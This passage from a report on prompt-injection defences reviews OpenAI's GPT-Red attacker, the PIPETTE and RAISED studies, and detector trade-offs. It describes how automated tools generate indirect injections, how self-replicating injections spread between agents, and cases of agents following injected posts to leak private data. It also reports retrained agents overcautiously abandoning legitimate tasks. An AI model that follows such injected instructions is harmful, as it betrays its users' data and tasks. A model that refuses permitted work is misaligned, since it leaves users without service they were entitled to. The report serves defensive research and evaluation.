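It is hard to know how much of the overall improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had also trained several of the earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The smaller experiments suggest that training against a strong attacker helps, but they can't show how much it helped GPT-5.6.

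### Why a new attacker is a harder test

GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low failure rate against GPT-Red may partly mean that the model has learned the patterns in those attacks. Akhi's classifier, for example, did much worse when the test included new types of attack.

GPT-Red had also finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, though it could still revise its drafts during a test. OpenAI expects more resistant models to help it train stronger attackers, which might do better against GPT-5.6.

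In harder tests, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left several sets of tasks out of training, including everything in agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests. OpenAI had chosen some of the attacks for their strength, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the lower scores.

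The results were much better against stored human attacks. When OpenAI replayed attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none succeeded, although the automatic judge wrongly counted one as a success. But people had written those attacks for older models, and a fixed test can quickly lose its value. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August versions, reports that Sol scored 100% on a set of known attacks hidden in connected services. GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 100%, so the test could not measure any further progress.

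OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) drops that test as too easy. It adds results for newer external attacks, which Gray Swan collected in two contests in 2026. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injections, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
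| Instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra was more resistant than Sol in every test, but the size of the improvement depends on the attacker. The success rate fell by a factor of 18 for GPT-Red's indirect injections and by a factor of about three for Gray Swan's. The 15 attempts allowed in the Gray Swan test do not explain the difference. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is still a factor of only about 3.5.

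The Gray Swan figures also have limits. The benchmark consists of 1,810 selected attacks, which are probably more effective than average, but they are stored attacks, so nobody adapted them to Astra. OpenAI also says the Astra version in this test had safeguards enabled, but doesn't say whether Sol did too.

The message board test fits this report's definition of prompt injection, although OpenAI does not classify it that way. An agent doing a browsing task comes across a message board where posts urge it to do things such as disclose private information. Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time, but it resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. However, it shows that a model can do well against the attacker used in its training and still fail often in an unfamiliar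 setting.

The Astra card describes a more direct check for jailbreaks, in which half of the fixed test prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. It mentions no such split for GPT-Red's injection tests, where one would be just as useful.

### Limits and secrecy

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and on jailbreaks. Some test scenarios are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which can make a perfect score impossible. OpenAI's copy of the contest also leaves out the safeguards around its products, so attacks succeed more often there than they would against the products themselves.

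OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use its capabilities. The released models get only the resistance that comes from training on its attacks. Preventing misuse is a good reason for secrecy, but outside researchers therefore can't repeat the comparison with people or run GPT-Red against their own agents and detectors. This makes tests such as Gray Swan's important for checking OpenAI's results.

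OpenAI has continued to use GPT-Red to look for new kinds of failure, and on 25 September 2026 it disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents in a simulation copied the injected text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm and saw no effects outside the simulation. Dziemian and colleagues note that researchers had described self-spreading injections as early as 2024. OpenAI plans to train future models not to copy such text. Outside commentators also recommend limiting which agents can write files or send messages, which would slow the spread even if a model followed the injected instructions.

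## Retraining a defence on what red teams find

Developers can train the next version of a defence on the attacks a red team has found, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Security teams call this purple teaming, because it combines the work of an attacking red team and a defending blue team. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that training on a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker defence.

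### The larger collection lost

The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model acting as an agent. Each tool uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes indirect injections. Both trained their models on the same 560 pairs of tasks, one from the user and one that the attacker wants done instead.

PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks in about 16,000 attempts. RL-Hammer made about twice as many attempts, 32,000, but broke 33.39% of the pairs and collected 4,282 working attacks.

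He and colleagues then retrained a copy of the agent on each collection. They tested the copies on 40 new pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in either copy's training. One was a stored set of injections, and the other two were search programs that revised each injection over up to 250 tries. The published figure, the highest of the three success rates, was 47.5% for the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the other agent.

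Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that those rates mean 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The researchers picked the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method. The first method, reinforcement learning, rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The second, imitation, trains it to copy what the original agent did when no injection was present. The last column of the table is for a third attack tool, which the researchers built.

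| Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. The evidence that a larger collection weakens the defence therefore comes mainly from the eight-task gap in the first row. If the two collections were equally good and the results are treated as separate samples, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The results are decent evidence that a larger collection need not help, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

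PIPETTE's tool found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on its collection gave the best defence in every row. This suggests that a large collection doesn't weaken the defence if the attacks are good training material.

The training method mattered at least as much as the collection. On PISmith's attacks, training Qwen3-4B by imitation instead of reinforcement learning cut hijacked tasks from 19 to 5, but it also cut the ordinary tasks the agent finished from 59 to 52 out of 97.

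### One technique in many wordings

He and colleagues blame repetition, at least in part. An attack tool earns a reward when an injection works, so once it has found a successful technique, reusing it on the next task earns more reward than looking for another. Both tools have a feature meant to encourage variety, but it responds to wording and not to how an attack works. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy its variety feature by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of rewordings may learn to resist one technique but remain vulnerable to others.

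To check this, the researchers had a language model briefly explain how each successful attack worked, without the details of its task. A program reduced the explanations to a small set of basic techniques. A second language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques accounted for attacks in a separate published set. If a tool kept discovering new techniques, the score should have kept rising as its collection grew.

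On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's stopped rising early and in places drifted down. PIPETTE's reached about 0.6.

The downward drift calls for some caution about the measure. A growing collection can't cover less than before, so the fall must come from the scoring. He and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks dominate the calculation that picks out the basic techniques, which would leave less room for rare ones. They also acknowledge that nobody has compared the scores with human judgments, and that low coverage may not be the only cause of the weaker defence. The tools differed in other ways too. PIPETTE's defence was trained on 12 pairs at each step and the others on four, so it was trained on each pair about five times instead of about twice. Training on equal numbers of attacks from each tool would be a cleaner test.

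Human red teams also repeat themselves. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Lambda grouped the 1,433 winning attacks and found that many used the same move against quite different agents, with only the vocabulary changed. *AutoPI* (2026) presents another automated attack tool and argues that red teams should look for substantially different attacks, since developers reuse the successful ones for training.

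A buyer should be wary of a vendor who advertises thousands of successful test attacks. Zorz suggests asking how many of them were really the same attack.

### Rewarding new techniques and checking each action

PIPETTE's attack tool keeps a list of the techniques it has already used. A successful attack earns an extra reward to the extent that the list does not explain it. A failed attack earns no extra reward, however unusual it is, so the tool gains nothing by writing nonsense. The program updates the list during training and keeps the old entries, so the tool cannot earn the reward again by returning to an earlier technique.

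The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Before each action, the agent writes out two checks:

1. Does the latest tool result contain an instruction or an attempt to change the task?
2. Does every action I am about to take serve what the user asked for?

Under the second check, a tool result may supply information for the user's task but cannot authorise a new one. For example, an email can provide the amount of an invoice the user wants to pay, but it can't add a second payment.

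A single reward at the end of a task gives the agent little guidance. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE adds feedback on each token the agent writes. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so the program can calculate how likely the agent would have been to write the same token under two different hints, one telling it to ignore the injection and one telling it to follow it. The feedback for a token is

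r = log(p_ignore / p_follow).

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first hint and 0.1 under the second, r is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, r is about −1.8 and training makes it less likely. In real use the agent gets neither hint.

He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B and tested each version against the stored attack set.

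| | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Retrained with the end-of-task reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks added | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With feedback on each token added | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Retraining on the varied collection accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. The two checks mainly helped the agent continue the user's task. The changes in the last column are small, since 65.0% is 63 of 97 tasks and 61.9% is 60.

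### How the retrained agents held up

The average hijacking rate across five kinds of stored attack on AgentDojo fell from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama. The search programs were a harder test, and the next table gives their success rates on the 40 weak spots for three models, with two other trained defences for comparison.

| Model and defence | First search program | Second search program |
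|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The fall from 92.5% to 10% is far too large to be due to chance. The final rates are less precise. The 10% is four tasks out of 40, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%.

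A stronger attacker would probably do better. The model writing the injections had only 4 billion parameters, stopped after about 250 tries and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tried by adapting their attacks to each one. PIPETTE's attack tool also practised only on the original agent, so it could not find weaknesses that the retraining created. Self-play, which OpenAI used for GPT-Red, can find such weaknesses.

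The test material may have slightly favoured PIPETTE, whose practice tasks come from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. The two share some tools and have some similar attack goals, although no task appears in both.

Retraining barely changed how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. Out of 97 tasks, Qwen3-4B completed three more than before and Llama one more, while the two larger models each completed one fewer. But under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed only 87.5 to 90% of the users' tasks, down from 97.5%.

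### What an agent loses when a detector is right

A detector can stop an injection and still leave the user without an answer. In these AgentDojo tests, when Prompt Guard 2 flags a tool result, the agent loses the entire result. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to pay an invoice, and someone has added an injected line to the email that contains it. The detector correctly flags the email, but the agent loses the amount and the account number as well as the injection. If one search had returned ten emails as a single result, the agent would lose all ten.

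He and colleagues measured the effect on two models, and *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) measured it on two more. Each cell shows the rate without a defence, then the rate with Prompt Guard 2.

| Model | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 10.3% | 44.5% → 25.5% | 61.9% → 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 4.6% | 33.1% → 18.1% | 40.2% → 32.0% |
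| Gemma 4 (12B) | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 48.5% → 49.5% |

When there was no attack, three of the four models finished as many tasks with the detector as without it, which fits Liu's finding that it rarely flags harmless tool results. Under attack, all four finished fewer tasks with the detector. Against one kind of attack, Prompt Guard 2 prevented every hijacking of the Llama agent, but the agent finished only 10.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 37.1% without the detector.

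The middle column overstates the loss because it includes runs in which the agent finished the user's task but also carried out the attacker's, which few users would call a success. Llama's loss is real even after allowing for this. Without a detector, it finished the user's task safely, meaning without also carrying out the attacker's, in at least 33.1 − 13.5 = 19.6% of runs, even if every hijacked run also finished the user's task. With Prompt Guard 2, it finished the user's task in at most 18.1% of runs, including any that were hijacked. For the other three models, the averages are not enough to tell whether the detector raised or lowered the share of tasks finished safely.

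Some of the loss may be avoidable. PIGuard, another trained detector, let through fewer attacks than Prompt Guard 2 on both models He and colleagues used, and the agents finished more tasks with it. A detector could also remove only the suspicious passage, but it would have to find exactly where the injection starts and ends. For an assistant that handles payments, losing the task may well be better than risking an attack. The operator should at least have the agent tell the user that something is missing.

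Retrained agents can abandon tasks too. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to change a password. The service emails a verification code, which the agent could read, but the retrained agent stops and asks the user for it. Training had taught it to distrust instructions in tool results, including those it needed to follow. In 11 such examples, the original models finished every task, agents trained by imitation finished none, and agents trained with a newer version of SecAlign finished five. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate the fault, so the results don't show how common it is.

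The RAISED training method includes practice tasks that an agent can finish only by following legitimate instructions in a tool result. It trains the agent to respond to text containing an injection as the original model would have responded to the same text without it. On Gemma, RAISED cut the hijacking rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of tasks finished under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point. The test used only stored attacks, so it doesn't show how well RAISED would work against an attacker who adapts.

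### Conditions for releasing a retrained classifier

A classifier also needs retraining as attacks change, and each new version could be worse than the last. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* (Bolloju, 2026) describes a procedure meant to prevent that. Bolloju gave the talk on 10 November 2026 at *realigned.online*, an online event held by the organisers of the CanSecWest security conference.

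Bolloju's classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and how it disguises that goal. It therefore deals with jailbreaks and other harmful requests more than with injections, but the procedure would suit an injection detector equally well:

1. With no real attacks to learn from, the team generates harmful prompts covering many combinations of goal and disguise. An automated judge checks the labels, and the team trains a first classifier.
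2. Once the classifier is in use, AI agents keep attacking it with new prompts.
3. The team collects the attacks that the classifier verifiably missed, along with legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked.
4. It retrains the classifier on both.
5. The new version ships only if recall holds and false positives stay within a set limit.

The abstract gives no figures for recall, false positives or the limit itself. It promises to show what the attacking agents found that the usual stored tests had missed, including attacks that the classifier passed with high confidence and harmless prompts that it refused. It also mentions sorting real false positives from many machine-generated reports. The design is sensible, but the abstract offers no evidence that the classifier improved from one version to the next.

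Using both kinds of error addresses a problem that Akhi ran into. Retraining a classifier on encoded attacks made it flag most harmless encoded texts too. A release test that included harmless encoded texts would have stopped that version, which might have passed a test with only ordinary messages.

If the attacking agents supply both the training and test attacks, recall can hold steady just because the classifier has learned one technique in many wordings. It would be better to test on entire techniques kept out of training. The harmless test texts should come from real users, because training on difficult harmless examples in PIDS-Bench fixed errors on prompts from the same authors but hardly any others.

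Checking that a classifier meets a low limit on false positives also requires a large test. If a classifier flags none of n harmless texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless texts with no false positives.

Repeated use weakens any fixed test. Suppose a version slightly over the limit has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the team tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The team can reduce this risk by testing the version it intends to ship once more, on fresh texts.

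When a classifier guards an agent, even a correct alarm can stop the agent from finishing the user's task. Recall and false positive rates do not count these lost tasks. An operator could add a third condition that the agent must safely finish a minimum share of users' tasks while under attack.
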